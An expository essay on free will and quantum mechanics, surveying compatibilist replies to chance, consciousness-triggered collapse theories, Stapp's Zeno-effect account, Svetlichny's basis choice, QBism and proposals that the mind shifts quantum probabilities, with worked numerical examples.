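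According to Hoefer's (2016) review, Ismael's book *How Physics Makes Us Free* compares the self to a corporation whose departments do different jobs. An executive committee receives incomplete reports about the surroundings and the corporation itself, reaches an overall judgement, and sends instructions back down. A person governs herself similarly when she sets aside an impulse for a distant plan. The committee's decisions have causes, but it still runs the corporation, and it would not run it better by making some decisions at random. Hoefer notes that the account leaves the role of consciousness unclear, as Ismael acknowledges.

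People may still feel that earlier causes compel them. In *Freedom Compulsion and Causation*, Ismael (2007) draws on Hume, who argued that we take the idea of compulsion from our own experience and wrongly project it onto regularities in nature. Under Newton's laws, the state of the world at one time fixes both earlier and later states. Causal claims add information that these laws leave out, namely P(O | do A), the probability of an outcome O if an agent does A. Agents need this information to get what they want. For example, giving up smoking would lower a smoker's risk of cancer, but taking mints for bad breath would not. On Ismael's account, causal relations therefore make control possible.

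The hardest objection to this view is van Inwagen's consequence argument. Its premises are that the distant past is not up to us and that the laws of nature are not up to us. If determinism is true, our acts follow from the past and the laws, so our acts are not up to us either. According to Hoefer, Ismael denies both premises. She holds that the laws partly describe a pattern that includes our acts, so our acts help to make the laws what they are. She also holds that if someone had chosen differently, some microscopic details of the past would have been different too. Hoefer, who had defended a similar view, thinks the point about the past is enough to answer the argument and finds Ismael's case for the point about the laws unclear.

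This seems the least secure part of the account. Hoefer himself says that Mary's choice does not cause the past to be different. If we ask what would follow from intervening on her choice, as with the mints and the smoking, we hold the past fixed. So the past may depend logically on Mary's choice, but she cannot affect it the way the farmer affects the harvest. Briegel and Müller say they have not yet seen a successful rebuttal of van Inwagen's argument. If they are right, determinism still threatens control, but this would not show that chance restores it.

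### What noise does to a choice

Suppose a doctor chooses between drug A and drug B for each patient and always has a clear reason to prefer one. At first she always acts on her reasons:

P(A | her reasons favour A) = 1

P(A | her reasons favour B) = 0

The difference between these probabilities, which is 1, measures how far her choice depends on her reasons. Now add a random process in her brain that makes her act against her reasons 5% of the time. The probabilities become 0.95 and 0.05, and the difference falls to 0.90. In general, if the process interferes with probability ε, the difference is

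(1 − ε) − ε = 1 − 2ε

At ε = 0.5 the difference is zero, and her patients' drugs might as well be chosen by coin toss. Even at ε = 0.05, the chance that she treats twenty patients in a row as she thinks best is only 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36.

Because of the noise, the doctor could have acted differently with exactly the same reasons, which is something libertarians value. But the noise also reduces her control, and it does so equally whether it comes from a quantum event or from a deterministic tremor that nobody can predict.

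She could recover most of what she has lost by making each choice three times and going with the majority. If the errors are independent, the chance of a wrong result is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or about 0.7%. So an agent with somewhat random parts can be very reliable if those parts are well organised.

A libertarian can reply that the example puts chance in the wrong place, after the doctor's reasons have favoured one drug. If her reasons for A and B were evenly balanced, a random push either way would do no harm, but it would not give her control over which drug the patient gets. The example refutes the idea that more openness always means more control, though it doesn't show that every kind of chance reduces control.

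### When an agent wants randomness

In the game of matching pennies, Ann and Ben each show heads or tails at the same moment. Ann wins a dollar from Ben if the coins match, and Ben wins a dollar from Ann if they differ. Let p be the probability that Ann shows heads. Her average winnings per round are

- 2p − 1 if Ben shows heads
- 1 − 2p if Ben shows tails

If Ben notices that Ann shows heads 60% of the time, he can show tails every time and win 20 cents a round on average. If he can predict each of her choices, he wins a dollar every round. But if Ann shows heads with probability 0.5, Ben's average winnings are zero whatever he does, so she has a strong reason to let a fair coin decide.

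In game theory, a mixed strategy is a rule that assigns probabilities to a player's options. In 1928 John von Neumann proved that in any game where two players have finitely many options and one's gain is the other's loss, each player has a best average result they can guarantee if mixed strategies are allowed. The doctor's 5% noise would not hurt Ann here, because reversing a fair coin's result some of the time still leaves even odds.

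Ann controls which strategy she uses, and by choosing p = 0.5 she protects herself against losing on average. She doesn't control whether the next coin shows heads, any more than the woman with the Geiger counter controls whether she gets soup. The randomness doesn't have to be fundamental either. A deterministic procedure would work just as well if Ben couldn't figure it out, and Ann would need quantum chance only against an opponent who could predict any deterministic process. Such opponents matter in cryptography. Briegel and Müller note that experts consider deterministic random-number generators insecure for some purposes, and that devices based on quantum events are already in use.

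Randomness also helps agents break ties and helps some animals escape predators. Briegel and Müller think it uncontroversial that an agent can use randomness in these ways. They think it is harder to say whether the particular result of a random process can also be the agent's own doing.

### More than small noise

Many compatibilists say they don't know whether determinism is true, and then discuss only the deterministic case. Briegel and Müller object that this treats chance as a small disturbance in an otherwise determined course of events. That description fits a laser, which emits each photon at random but emits so many that the beam's brightness hardly varies. In other cases, a single chance event has a noticeable effect. When physicists send electrons one at a time through two slits, each electron makes a visible spot at an unpredictable place. Some online casinos use quantum devices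 to deal cards, so the path of one photon can affect a player's bank balance.

A similar disagreement appears in a reply to the neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky, who denies that people have free will. According to *Undetermined* (2025), Sapolsky seems to accept that quantum events are truly random but argues that individual ones do not affect anything at larger scales. Briegel and Müller's examples show that they sometimes do, but a casino's equipment is designed to amplify a single photon, and showing that anything similar happens in a brain requires separate evidence. Still, Briegel and Müller are right that someone who is neutral about determinism has to explain how agents could act in a world with significant chance, and not merely criticise libertarians for failing to do so.

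Briegel and Müller offer a model that Briegel and a colleague had developed for artificial agents. The agent stores fragments of past experience, called clips, in a network where each link has a probability of being followed. A perception activates one clip, which activates another at random, and so on until a clip triggers an action. If the action brings a reward, every link on the path to it becomes more probable. If a path has two links, each with a probability of 0.5, the agent takes it 25% of the time. Once rewards have raised both probabilities to 0.9, it takes the path 81% of the time. The agent can also create new clips by varying old ones, which lets it find options it has never encountered.

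The probabilities therefore record the agent's past actions and their results. For this reason, Briegel and Müller hold that the resulting action is the agent's own and not an accident, even if a replay of the same moment might end differently. They admit that nothing explains why one step occurred instead of another, and that in most situations the agent would behave much the same if a deterministic procedure supplied the random numbers. The second admission supports the view they are criticising, because a deterministic machine could also have the learned probabilities that explain why the agent usually acts sensibly. The agent's history affects what it does, but the model does not show that the agent settles which of the remaining possibilities occurs.

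### How much chance a compatibilist can allow

The obvious compatibilist reply is that only some kinds of chance matter. Mackie (2018), in *Compatibilism, Indeterminism, and Chance*, gives examples that no one should see as a threat to free will: random events in distant galaxies, or a chance meeting between someone's parents. In another example, her friend Alan decides to buy a book, though there was a real chance that he would die while deliberating. It would be absurd to tell him afterwards that he had not decided freely because he might have died first. Mackie concludes that every compatibilist should accept that free will is compatible with indeterminism as well as determinism.

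The reply is harder to make when the decision itself is subject to chance. Libertarians typically hold that Alan's decision was directly free only if, with the same past and the same laws, he could have done something else at that moment. Suddenly dying would not count as doing something else. Mackie thinks that compatibilists can accept this kind of chance without giving up their case against libertarians, though not trivially.

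Suppose Alan had a 1% chance of deciding against the book. If compatibilists say that he therefore lacked control, then whether people are free depends on fine details of physics, which many compatibilists wanted to avoid. If they say that he had control, they must give up step 4 of the dilemma, because nothing fixed what he would do. The doctor's case suggests that they can respond by treating control as a matter of degree, since a 1% chance of acting against one's reasons lowers the doctor's measure of control only from 1 to 0.98. They can then say that chance need not destroy control but does not add to it, which is all that the view in this section requires.

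Potter, Ellis and Mitchell (2025, *Reframing the Free Will Debate*) would also object to the doctor's case, because it starts with a deterministic brain and adds occasional random faults. They call this picture "determinism-plus-randomness" and find it even among libertarians. They argue that no physical system has infinitely precise properties, and that in chaotic systems such as the brain this imprecision constantly leaves the future open. People would then not need a special source of freedom, and the real puzzle would be how they manage to do what they want when so much else could happen. They answer that the low-level laws don't fully determine what happens, which allows the organisation of a living thing to help direct it. In a companion paper, *Chance, Choice, and Control* (2025), Potter and Mitchell conclude that an agent can control an act that physics leaves undetermined.

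*The Disutility of Indeterminism* (2025), a commentary on the companion paper, questions why anyone would want this openness. It argues that a choice is a person's own if it comes from their character, desires and deliberation. Being able to choose otherwise while all of these stayed the same would disconnect the person from the choice. The commentary also points out that, on Potter and Mitchell's own account, control emerges only when something constrains the low-level indeterminism.

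The commentary seems right, because if organisms gain control by preventing unwanted possibilities, they gain more control as chance has less effect, just as the doctor does by choosing three times. Potter and colleagues could answer that organisation would have nothing to direct if the laws of physics determined every outcome. But this treats organisation and physics as competing causes, much like "me" and "physics" in the picture that Yudkowsky rejects. The arrangement of a car engine's parts affects what the engine does even if Newton's laws fix every movement, since the same parts in a heap would not turn the wheels.

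## The view that the mind causes collapse or chooses what is measured

Standard quantum mechanics leaves open two things that a mind might determine. Its equations do not specify when a superposition collapses, because the theory has no exact definition of "measurement", and they do not specify which measurement takes place. Some physicists and philosophers have proposed that consciousness triggers collapse. Others have proposed that an agent chooses what is measured, and therefore which property gets a definite value in the collapse. Neither role requires changing the Born rule, but physics needs neither if all human influence works through ordinary causes.

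### Wigner's friend

Eugene Wigner's 1961 argument extends the measurement problem to people. Suppose a friend of Wigner's looks at a pointer that shows whether a system is 0 or 1. If the Schrödinger equation applies to the friend as well as to the pointer, the result (leaving out the pointer) is

0.6 |0⟩|friend sees 0⟩ + 0.8 |1⟩|friend sees 1⟩

Wigner then asks the friend what he saw, and the friend names one result. If the state collapses only when Wigner hears the answer, the friend had no definite experience until then. Wigner called this absurd "because it implies that my friend was in a state of suspended animation" (quoted in Chalmers and McQueen, *Consciousness and the Collapse of the Wave Function*, 2021). He had no such objection to an atom in superposition. He inferred that conscious beings play a different role in quantum mechanics from measuring devices, and that conscious beings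 cannot obey the linear Schrödinger equation.

The argument shows at most that collapse has happened by the time anyone is aware of the result. It could have happened earlier, in the pointer, whether or not a friend was watching. Mackintosh (2019) notes in *Wigner's friend in context* that most physicists assume something like this in their daily work, and on that assumption the friend makes no difference. In the many-worlds interpretation, the friend sees each result on a separate branch.

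Wigner himself was tentative. Mackintosh points out that the essay first appeared in an anthology of "partly-baked ideas", a subtitle that most reprints omit, and that Wigner later publicly gave up the view. In the essay's conclusion, which Laussy reproduces in *Wigner61a*, Wigner wrote that earlier speculations on the subject had turned out to be wrong or unprovable and that he would not be greatly surprised if his own did too. A review, *The Quantum Measurement Problem* (2025), calls the hypothesis discredited and repeats the physicist John Bell's joking question about whether the first collapse had to wait thousands of millions of years for a single-celled creature, or perhaps someone with a PhD, to appear.

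### Consciousness that resists superposition

Chalmers and McQueen try to turn Wigner's suggestion into an exact theory. They don't endorse it, and both have considerable sympathy for many-worlds, but they think people dismiss it too quickly. Many physicists reject it because it seems to require dualism, the view that the mind is not physical. Many philosophers reject dualism because they believe physics leaves no gap for a non-physical mind to fill. Collapse looks like such a gap, so neither reason counts against holding dualism and Wigner's suggestion together. Chalmers and McQueen add that consciousness could trigger collapse even if it were a complex physical property.

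Their basic idea is that consciousness resists superposition. Suppose a particle is in a superposition of two places. A detector that isn't conscious becomes entangled with it. When someone looks at the detector, her eye and the early visual areas of her brain become entangled too. The superposition lasts until it reaches the physical correlate of her consciousness, meaning the physical states that match her conscious states one for one. Then the brain, eye, detector and particle all collapse to one result, with probabilities given by the Born rule.

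The simplest version would forbid superpositions of consciousness altogether. It fails because of the quantum Zeno effect: the more often someone measures a system, the harder it is for the system to change. Suppose a system starts in |0⟩ and, left alone, turns smoothly into |1⟩ over one second. After t seconds, its state is

cos(90° × t) |0⟩ + sin(90° × t) |1⟩

If someone measures whether it is 0 or 1 at N equal intervals during that second, the state turns through only 90°/N between measurements. The probability of finding 0 every time is

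[cos²(90°/N)]ᴺ

This is 0 for a single measurement at the end, 0.25 for two measurements, 0.78 for ten and 0.98 for a hundred. With continuous measurement, the system never leaves |0⟩.

A strict ban on superpositions of consciousness would have the same effect as measuring consciousness continuously. Under the Schrödinger equation, a system can move from one definite state to another only through superpositions of the two, so a person's conscious state could never change. As Chalmers and McQueen observe, nobody could wake from a nap, and a universe that began without consciousness would never acquire any.

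### Gradual collapse

Chalmers and McQueen therefore allow superpositions of consciousness but make them unstable. They adapt a theory by the physicist Philip Pearle, in which collapse is gradual and random. Pearle compares it to a game between two gamblers. For the state 0.6 |0⟩ + 0.8 |1⟩, one gambler starts with $36 and the other with $64. They repeatedly toss a fair coin, and the loser of each toss pays the winner a dollar, until one of them has all the money. Since the game is fair, the first gambler's average holding stays at $36. At the end that gambler has either $100 or nothing, so the chance of winning is 0.36. In Pearle's theory, the squared amplitudes fluctuate like the gamblers' money until one of them reaches 1, and the probabilities agree with the Born rule.

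The speed of the game in Pearle's theory depends on how differently the parts of the superposition distribute mass. Chalmers and McQueen make it depend on how different the experiences are. They take their measure of this difference from the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory, which assigns each system a number, Φ, for how far its causal powers go beyond those of its parts taken separately. Roughly, a system with nonzero Φ is conscious unless it contains, or is part of, a system with a higher Φ. In the simplest example, two units swap states at every step, so each unit's next state depends on the other, and the pair has a Φ of 1.

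Φ alone can't be what resists superposition. Someone in a superposition of seeing a green screen and seeing a blue one might have the same Φ in both parts, and then nothing would make the superposition collapse. Chalmers and McQueen instead use the theory's fuller description of a conscious state, which they call its Q-shape. A superposition of two Q-shapes collapses faster the further apart they are.

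This solution weakens the original motivation. Wigner brought in consciousness because superposed experiences seemed absurd to him, and the new model permits them, though usually only brief or slight ones. Chalmers and McQueen call this a significant drawback and say it is far from clear what such an experience would be like. They also have to choose the rate of collapse carefully, because experience freezes if it is too fast, and people spend long periods in superpositions of quite different experiences if it is too slow.

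Okon and Sebastián (2022), in *The Subjective-Objective Collapse Model*, defend a similar theory that suits people who think consciousness is physical. They also use Pearle's equations, but with collapse towards definite values of whichever physical property consciousness either is or always accompanies. In their original version, this property was the amount of integrated information (Φ), and the green and blue screens count against that version. According to Chalmers and McQueen, Okon and Sebastián replied that decoherence makes superpositions of different experiences with equal Φ extremely unlikely.

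Okon and Sebastián answer the Zeno problem by arguing that the collapse term in the equation drops to zero once the property has a definite value, so the system's ordinary evolution can then change that value. The balance between collapse and ordinary evolution depends on a new constant of nature. They argue by analogy with Pearle's theory that a suitable value for this constant should exist, but they don't calculate one.

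They also consider an objection from philosophy of mind. If a brain made of silicon chips could be conscious, then conscious systems may have no more in common physically than tables do, and there would be no single property to put into the equation. They reply that quantum mechanics allows a measurable quantity for any set of perfectly distinguishable states, so one could define the property by grouping all the conscious states together, whatever the systems are made of. This seems to work mathematically, but a basic law of nature that applied to such a mixed collection would be very unlike the laws physicists have found so far.

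### Looking for collapse in a quantum computer

These theories make different predictions from ordinary quantum mechanics. A plus-or-minus measurement gives very different results for a superposition than for a system that has already collapsed to |0⟩ or |1⟩. If consciousness triggered collapse, it would therefore change the odds in some later measurements by destroying interference, even though it had no effect on whether the system became 0 or 1.

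Physicists have observed interference in molecules of about 2,000 atoms, which counts against combining fast collapse with the view that even very simple matter is conscious. Integrated information theory attributes a little consciousness to some very small systems, so Chalmers and McQueen suggest preparing the pair of swapping units in a superposition of states with different Q-shapes. If the usual interference appeared, it would refute the combination of standard integrated information theory and fast collapse. In 2016 physicists built a quantum gate that superposes swapping two bits with leaving them alone, but this gate doesn't test the combination because its bits lack the two-way feedback that gives the pair of units its Φ.

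Chalmers and McQueen think it would be foolhardy to bet against ever larger superpositions in quantum computers. If these are achieved, a defender of the idea that consciousness causes collapse could still raise the threshold for consciousness, slow down the collapse or adopt a different theory of consciousness. These options make the idea hard to refute with small devices. Looking for interference in a human being isolated from the environment would be far more decisive, but such an experiment may never be possible.

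McQueen has since found that even the small test is more complicated than it seemed. In *Quantum Superpositions of Conscious States in a Minimal Integrated Information Model*, McQueen, Durham and Müller (2023) designed a circuit in which two photons repeatedly swap states in a loop. They proved that a theory with too few collapse terms can't generally make the rate of collapse follow the differences between experiences. With only one term, each experience gets a position on a line, and the rate depends on the distances between positions. But if three experiences all differ equally from one another, no three positions on a line can represent them, because three points on a line can't all be the same distance apart.

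The number of terms grows very quickly with the size of the system. Chalmers and McQueen's formula gives 2²ⁿ⁺¹(2ⁿ − 1) terms for n units, which is 96 for a pair and over two billion for ten units. The latest version of integrated information theory also assigns the same experience to all four states of the pair, so a superposition of them would no longer test the proposal.

### Rolling the dice

Chalmers and McQueen apply the hypothesis that consciousness triggers collapse to action as well as perception. A person's brain might enter a superposition of two experiences, choosing to raise her left hand and choosing to raise her right. The superposition would then collapse to one of these experiences, and the corresponding hand would go up.

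They raise the obvious objection themselves: consciousness then does no more than roll the dice. If the amplitude for raising the left hand is 0.6, then

P(left | consciousness triggers the collapse) = P(left | something else triggers it) = 0.36

Beings with no consciousness, whose brain states collapsed for some other reason, would behave just as people do and would even say "I am conscious". A classical computer with a pseudorandom number generator could produce the same patterns of behaviour.

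Chalmers and McQueen concede that most of this is correct. They still maintain that consciousness actually causes collapse in our world, so an explanation that left it out would be incomplete. They add that consciousness may explain why people behave in definite ways at all, and they doubt that it needs a role that nothing else could fill. They deliberately set aside free will.

Their answer may satisfy someone who only wants consciousness to cause something, but it offers much less to someone who wants to influence which hand goes up. If a woman's reasons have made the chance of raising her left hand 0.95, they did so before the collapse, through the ordinary evolution of her brain's state. Triggering the collapse gives her no further influence over the choice.

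Chalmers and McQueen sketch a variant that gives the mind a stronger role, in which collapse follows the Born rule in perception but not in action. The experience of choosing would bias collapses towards more intelligent behaviour, much as the mind alters the probabilities in Eddington's account. They do not find this variant especially attractive, because it gives up the simplicity of quantum theory, and they note that experiments might refute it.

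### A dualist's doubts

Some dualists hope that collapse would let a non-physical mind act on the brain without breaking any law of physics. The philosopher Alin Cucu sympathises with dualism but thinks this hope is premature. In *Does Consciousness-Collapse Quantum Mechanics Facilitate Dualistic Mental Causation?*, Cucu (2020) first points out that when a superposition of two energies collapses to one of them, energy is conserved at best on average over many cases. This does not greatly trouble Cucu, since physicists tolerate other collapse theories with the same defect, but it removes one of the main reasons for bringing quantum mechanics into the debate.

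Cucu's more serious objections concern control. If mental states merely follow brain states, and a physical property of the brain triggers collapse, then a separate mind contributes nothing. If consciousness triggers collapse, it has an effect, but the person still does not direct the result. Dualists who believe in free will want her to direct the result when she acts but not when she observes, because then she could choose which way an electron's spin points, which Cucu calls a "Jedi" power. The mechanism is the same in both cases, so it looks arbitrary to say she can direct the result in only one of them.

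A mind that directed collapses when a person acts would still have to respect the Born rule's frequencies. If four actions have equal amplitudes, each will happen about 25% of the time in the long run, and the person cannot raise one of them to 40% by willing it. It would help if several brain states led to the same action, but if three of four equally likely states made her raise her arm, she would still do something else a quarter of the time. People who mean to raise an arm hardly ever do something else. Cucu concludes that dualists need a theory of natural laws that allows for violations, and wonders why they should bring in quantum mechanics at all.

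The example is somewhat unfair to the proposal, because a person's wishes would normally have shaped the state of her brain already, and the four actions would rarely have equal amplitudes. But this doesn't help a dualist much, because if the brain sets the amplitudes, the separate mind still has no influence on what she does.

### The power to choose a measurement

An agent who chooses what to measure can influence the outcome much more. For example, suppose vertically polarised photons meet ten polarising filters in a row, the first turned 9° from the vertical, the second 18°, and so on up to 90°. A photon that reaches a filter has a probability of cos² 9°, or about 0.976, of passing it. About 78% of the photons get through all ten and come out horizontally polarised. With a hundred filters and smaller steps, about 98% do. With only the last filter, at 90°, none would get through.

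The figures are the same as for the Zeno effect. An experimenter can hold a state still by repeating one measurement, or steer it almost anywhere by changing the measurement in small steps. Every photon obeys the Born rule at every filter. So an agent who could choose the measurements made on her own brain might have great influence over her actions without changing the probability of any single result.

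### Stapp's questions

The physicist Henry Stapp has built a theory of free action on this possibility. He adds a mental process, which he calls asking a question of nature, to von Neumann's collapse and Schrödinger evolution. As Cucu describes the theory, a typical question is "Am I moving my finger?", which corresponds to measuring whether the brain is in a state that would lead to the movement. The answer is a matter of chance. If it is yes, the person repeats the question through effort, so rapidly that the Zeno effect keeps the brain state from changing.

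The agent in Stapp's theory can therefore affect how long a brain state lasts, and so how likely the action is, but she does not choose the answer to any one question. Cucu reports an objection by the philosopher David Bourget, who worked out how often she would fail. Suppose she has 100 milliseconds to act, each question takes 20 to 50 milliseconds, and the probability of a yes is one half each time. She then gets two to five attempts, and the probability that they all fail ranges from 0.5² = 0.25 down to 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.03. Even a 3% failure rate is far higher than people experience. Stapp answered that the questions might be less than a millisecond apart, because people feel a rapid series of them as a single effort. She would then get at least a hundred attempts in the same 100 milliseconds, and at even odds they would almost never all fail.

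But after a no, the brain is in a state that doesn't lead to the movement, and rapidly repeating the same question would hold it there too. In the one-second example above, a hundred measurements left the system only about a 2% chance of ever being found in |1⟩. The chance of a yes returns to one half only if the brain has time to change or the agent asks a different question in between. For instance, if a 0-or-1 measurement gives 0, a plus-or-minus measurement followed by another 0-or-1 measurement gives 1 half the time. A mind could repeat this until it got the result it wanted, but it would have to select exactly the right measurements on its own brain, and nobody is aware of doing anything like that.

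Cucu adds that willing something does not feel like asking a question. He also notes that in a 2017 book Stapp no longer treats nature's answers as random but lets them favour the values of the person asking. This seems to break the Born rule, which Stapp had earlier insisted on keeping. It is also unclear whether interference in a warm brain lasts long enough for any of this to work.

### Choosing without a law

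The physicist George Svetlichny wants to keep the Born rule because a will that could change its odds could also send signals faster than light. Svetlichny (2018), in *How Free Will Could Will*, therefore gives the will a different task, which is to choose the basis of a collapse: the set of alternatives to which the state can collapse. Normally the measuring device determines this. But the entangled state of Alice's and Bob's photons, for example, has the same form in two bases:

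(|0⟩|0⟩ + |1⟩|1⟩)/√2 = (|plus⟩|plus⟩ + |minus⟩|minus⟩)/√2

Such a state might collapse to two 0s or two 1s in one basis, or to two pluses or two minuses in another. The Born rule gives the odds within each basis but no odds for which basis applies. Svetlichny suggests that groups of molecules in the body reach states like this, and that the choice between bases is an elementary act of free will that follows no law, "not even of probability".

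The choice could affect behaviour if, for example, one basis included a result that made a nerve cell fire and the other did not. The cell would have to respond to both halves of the pair together, because each half on its own gives the same even mixture in either basis. The two amplitudes would also have to be equal, because a pair with amplitudes of 0.6 and 0.8, for example, has only one form of this kind. Svetlichny accepts that exact ambiguity is too rare to be physically plausible and suggests that near ambiguity would be enough. He also acknowledges that nobody has established that collapse occurs in systems of this size.

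In this theory, the molecular states make the choices, though they have no thoughts or wishes and cease to exist when they act. Together they form the free part of a person, whom Svetlichny calls Zoe. She becomes conscious of a decision only after they have made it. Svetlichny takes these acts as basic because if each one required a prior decision, which would itself be an act, none could begin. He answers the charge that they are mere luck by arguing that luck normally involves probabilities, and that calling every uncaused act lucky begs the question.

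He may be right about the word "luck", but if Zoe's wishes do not explain the choice of basis, it is hard to see why the choice is hers. Svetlichny says that the molecular agents are free but obedient, and offers entanglement as a model of how they act together. But entanglement correlates the results of measurements, while the agents need to coordinate their choices of basis. If Zoe's wishes did guide those choices, the choices would follow a pattern and so would not be lawless.

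### QBism

QBism, originally short for Quantum Bayesianism, is one of the knowledge-based readings. It also puts the agent's choice of measurement at the centre, but it has no physical collapse for her to cause. Fuchs (2017), in *Notwithstanding Bohr, the Reasons for QBism*, treats all quantum probabilities as an agent's personal degrees of belief about what she will experience if she acts on some part of the world. The Born rule is then a standard of consistency for those beliefs. If she has decided what to expect from measurements of a particle's spin along three perpendicular directions, the rule determines what she should expect along any fourth.

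On this view, a measurement is an action an agent takes. Fuchs identifies the action with the full set of possible results, and the agent's experience with one of them. The action can be a laboratory experiment or a run across a busy street. The apparatus is like an artificial hand for the agent. The result does not exist until the agent acts, and Fuchs describes it as "unpredictable, undetermined". Schack (2022), in *A QBist reads Merleau-Ponty*, adds that physical law determines neither the result nor its probability.

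QBists can therefore avoid the puzzle about Wigner's friend. They take the superposition to express only Wigner's expectations about what will happen when he acts on the laboratory, so it doesn't imply that the friend inside is in suspended animation.

The agent chooses her action, and with it the range of possible results, but not which of those results occurs. Fuchs was concerned about this limit because of a problem facing his teacher, the physicist John Wheeler. If observers take part in creating the world, it may seem that they should be able to move objects by thought. In QBism they can't, because an agent's beliefs don't affect what happens to her when she acts. She can still compare P(O | do A) with P(O | do B) and choose accordingly, as the farmer does with the frost covers. But these probabilities are her own degrees of belief, so there is no objective chance for her to raise or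 lower.

Schack claims that agents have genuine freedom under QBism. He thinks a complete description of the world from outside would reduce them to biological machines, and QBism denies that such a description exists. But he also defines agents as entities that can act freely on the world around them. If QBism is right, it removes one reason to doubt free will, though it assumes the agent's freedom without explaining it.

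### Where the question comes from

In a laboratory, the experimenter chooses what to measure. She turns her filter to 60° because she wants to see what happens, and her wish moves her hand as it would in any ordinary action. Physicists treat the angle as given because they are calculating what the photon does, not what she does. They also assume that her choice is uncorrelated with any hidden facts about the photon. None of this requires her decision to involve a quantum event.

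There is no separate experimenter inside the brain. If the brain's physical state determines which question comes next, the agent's influence works through ordinary causes, with the quantum measurement as one step among them. If the choice of question is random, one chance event has replaced another. Stapp treats the asking of the question as basic and says, in a passage Cucu quotes, that the rules connecting the mind to particular measurements are not yet known, whereas Svetlichny holds that no such rules exist.

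An agent-causal libertarian could say that the person herself causes the choice of question, but could also say, without mentioning measurement, that she causes her decision to raise a hand. Quantum theory would provide a way for the choice of question to affect the body, but the worry about luck would apply to that choice as much as to the decision to raise a hand. If another quantum event in the brain determined the question, something would also have to determine what was measured in that event.

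## The view that the mind shifts the odds, and the tests of it

Triggering a collapse does not let a person influence its result. But if she could make the collapses in her own brain more likely to produce the results she wanted, she would have real influence over what she did. Eddington came to this idea reluctantly in 1928, and several later writers have defended versions of it more willingly. If minds did this, the Born rule would be false for the collapses they influenced.

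Turning a filter also changes the odds, but only by changing the physical arrangement, as the Born rule allows. The bolder claim is that the odds can change while the arrangement stays the same. For a system in the state 0.6 |0⟩ + 0.8 |1⟩, it amounts to

P(0 | same state, same measurement, someone wills 0) > 0.36

Evidence for the view has to show that outcomes depart from the odds the Born rule gives for the quantum state. If a person's intention alters the quantum state of her brain, and the odds change as a result, the Born rule still holds, so the change doesn't support the view.

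### Raising the odds at a synapse

The neurophysiologist John Eccles and the physicist Friedrich Beck looked for the mind's influence at synapses, the junctions where one nerve cell passes a signal to another. When an impulse reaches a synapse, the first cell sometimes releases a packet of transmitter, a chemical that acts on the second cell, but often releases nothing. Beck and Eccles proposed in 1992 that a quantum event determines whether this release, called exocytosis, occurs.

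Beck and Eccles's argument, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quantum Approaches to Consciousness* explains it, starts with the energy that quantum processes need to stand out from thermal motion. At room temperature, this is about a hundredth of an electronvolt. At a site a few nanometres across, something with an effective mass below about ten electron masses would meet this condition. In the model, a particle-like excitation can tunnel through an energy barrier, which makes the cell release its transmitter. Tunnelling takes at most about 10⁻¹² seconds, a thousandth of the time that the fastest cellular processes need, so Beck and Eccles could treat the trigger separately from the rest of the cell. The model gives release probabilities between 0 and 0.7, which agrees with observation.

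Nothing so far involves a mind, but Eccles was a dualist and wanted a way for the mind to affect the brain. The 1992 paper proposes that an intention works by "momentarily increasing the probability of exocytosis". *The effect of silent thinking on the cerebral cortex* sets out the dualist hypothesis behind this proposal. It compares the mind's action to a probability field in quantum mechanics, which has neither mass nor energy but can have effects at tiny sites. In *Quantum Processes in the Brain* (1998), Beck and Eccles again linked conscious action to collapse at the synapse. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, however, they gave no further justification for the assumption that intentions raise the probability of exocytosis, and Beck later wrote that science cannot answer questions about the mind.

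The idea is attractive because a small change in probability at each synapse could have a reliable effect across many. Suppose, for illustration, that impulses reach 10,000 synapses at once, and each has a 0.3 chance of releasing transmitter. About 3,000 will do so, with a typical random variation of about 46. If an intention raised each chance to 0.35, a single synapse would release transmitter only one more time in every twenty impulses, on average. But about 3,500 of the 10,000 synapses would now release it at once, an increase of about eleven times the typical variation.

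But the mind would have to raise the odds at the right synapses and leave the rest alone. Mental activity is associated with large, coordinated groups of nerve cells, and independent random events at single synapses would most plausibly produce a random network. Beck suggested ways in which order might arise from the noise, but according to the encyclopedia the problem is unsolved. The fuller quotation in Closer to Truth's *Beck-Eccles's Quantum Processes in the Synapse* places the increase "in selected cortical areas", but leaves open what selects them. If the brain's own activity picks out the synapses, it could presumably also raise their odds by ordinary chemistry. If a separate mind picks them out, the person is unaware of it, which was also a difficulty for Stapp's theory.

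### Free will as a departure from the Born rule

In *Quantum randomness and free will*, Mandayam Nayakar and Srikanth (2010) agree with critics of quantum free will that neither determinism nor chance with fixed odds gives a person control. They conclude that a free will has to change the odds, not that chance is useless to an agent.

They divide reality into an objective level, where quantum mechanics holds, and a subjective level of thoughts, emotions and will. A free act is one that the objective past does not completely determine and that depends on something subjective. The will can bring about any result that has some chance of occurring, but no other. Suppose a system has three possible results, with amplitudes 0.6, 0.8 and 0. The will could make the first result occur every time but could never produce the third. Getting the first result a thousand times in a row would violate the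 Born rule statistically, even though that result was possible each time.

Mandayam Nayakar, Omkar and Srikanth (2012), in *Libertarian free will and quantum indeterminism*, turn this into a formula. A person's desires and habits give a set of probabilities P for her options. Her understanding of what would be best recommends another set, Pᵁ. The strength of her will is a number σ between 0 and 1, and the odds of what she actually does are

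P′ = σPᵁ + (1 − σ)P

In one of their examples, someone chooses between coffee, tea and alcohol. Her desires give the three drinks probabilities of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, but on health grounds they should be 0.5, 0.5 and 0. If σ is 0.5, the probabilities become 0.375, 0.375 and 0.25, and if σ is 1, she never chooses alcohol.

The formula also separates freedom from unpredictability. A "Saint" with σ near 1 reliably does good, and a "Hardcore Criminal" with σ near 0 and wicked desires reliably does evil. A "Conscientious Criminal" with the same wicked desires and σ at one half is the hardest of the three to predict, though his free will falls between theirs.

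It is less clear that the model explains control. It does not explain why this criminal does good on one occasion and evil on the next, so the worry about luck returns for anyone whose σ is below 1. Mandayam Nayakar and colleagues also concede that they have not explained why σ differs between people, and that moral responsibility would require such an explanation. A more basic difficulty is that the formula does not need new physics. They suggest that the understanding is located in the prefrontal cortex, a part of the brain involved in planning. If so, a brain in which planning restrains desire could reach the odds P′ through the ordinary evolution of its quantum state. They would answer that such a person lacks the liberty to choose deliberately, but compatibilists dispute this.

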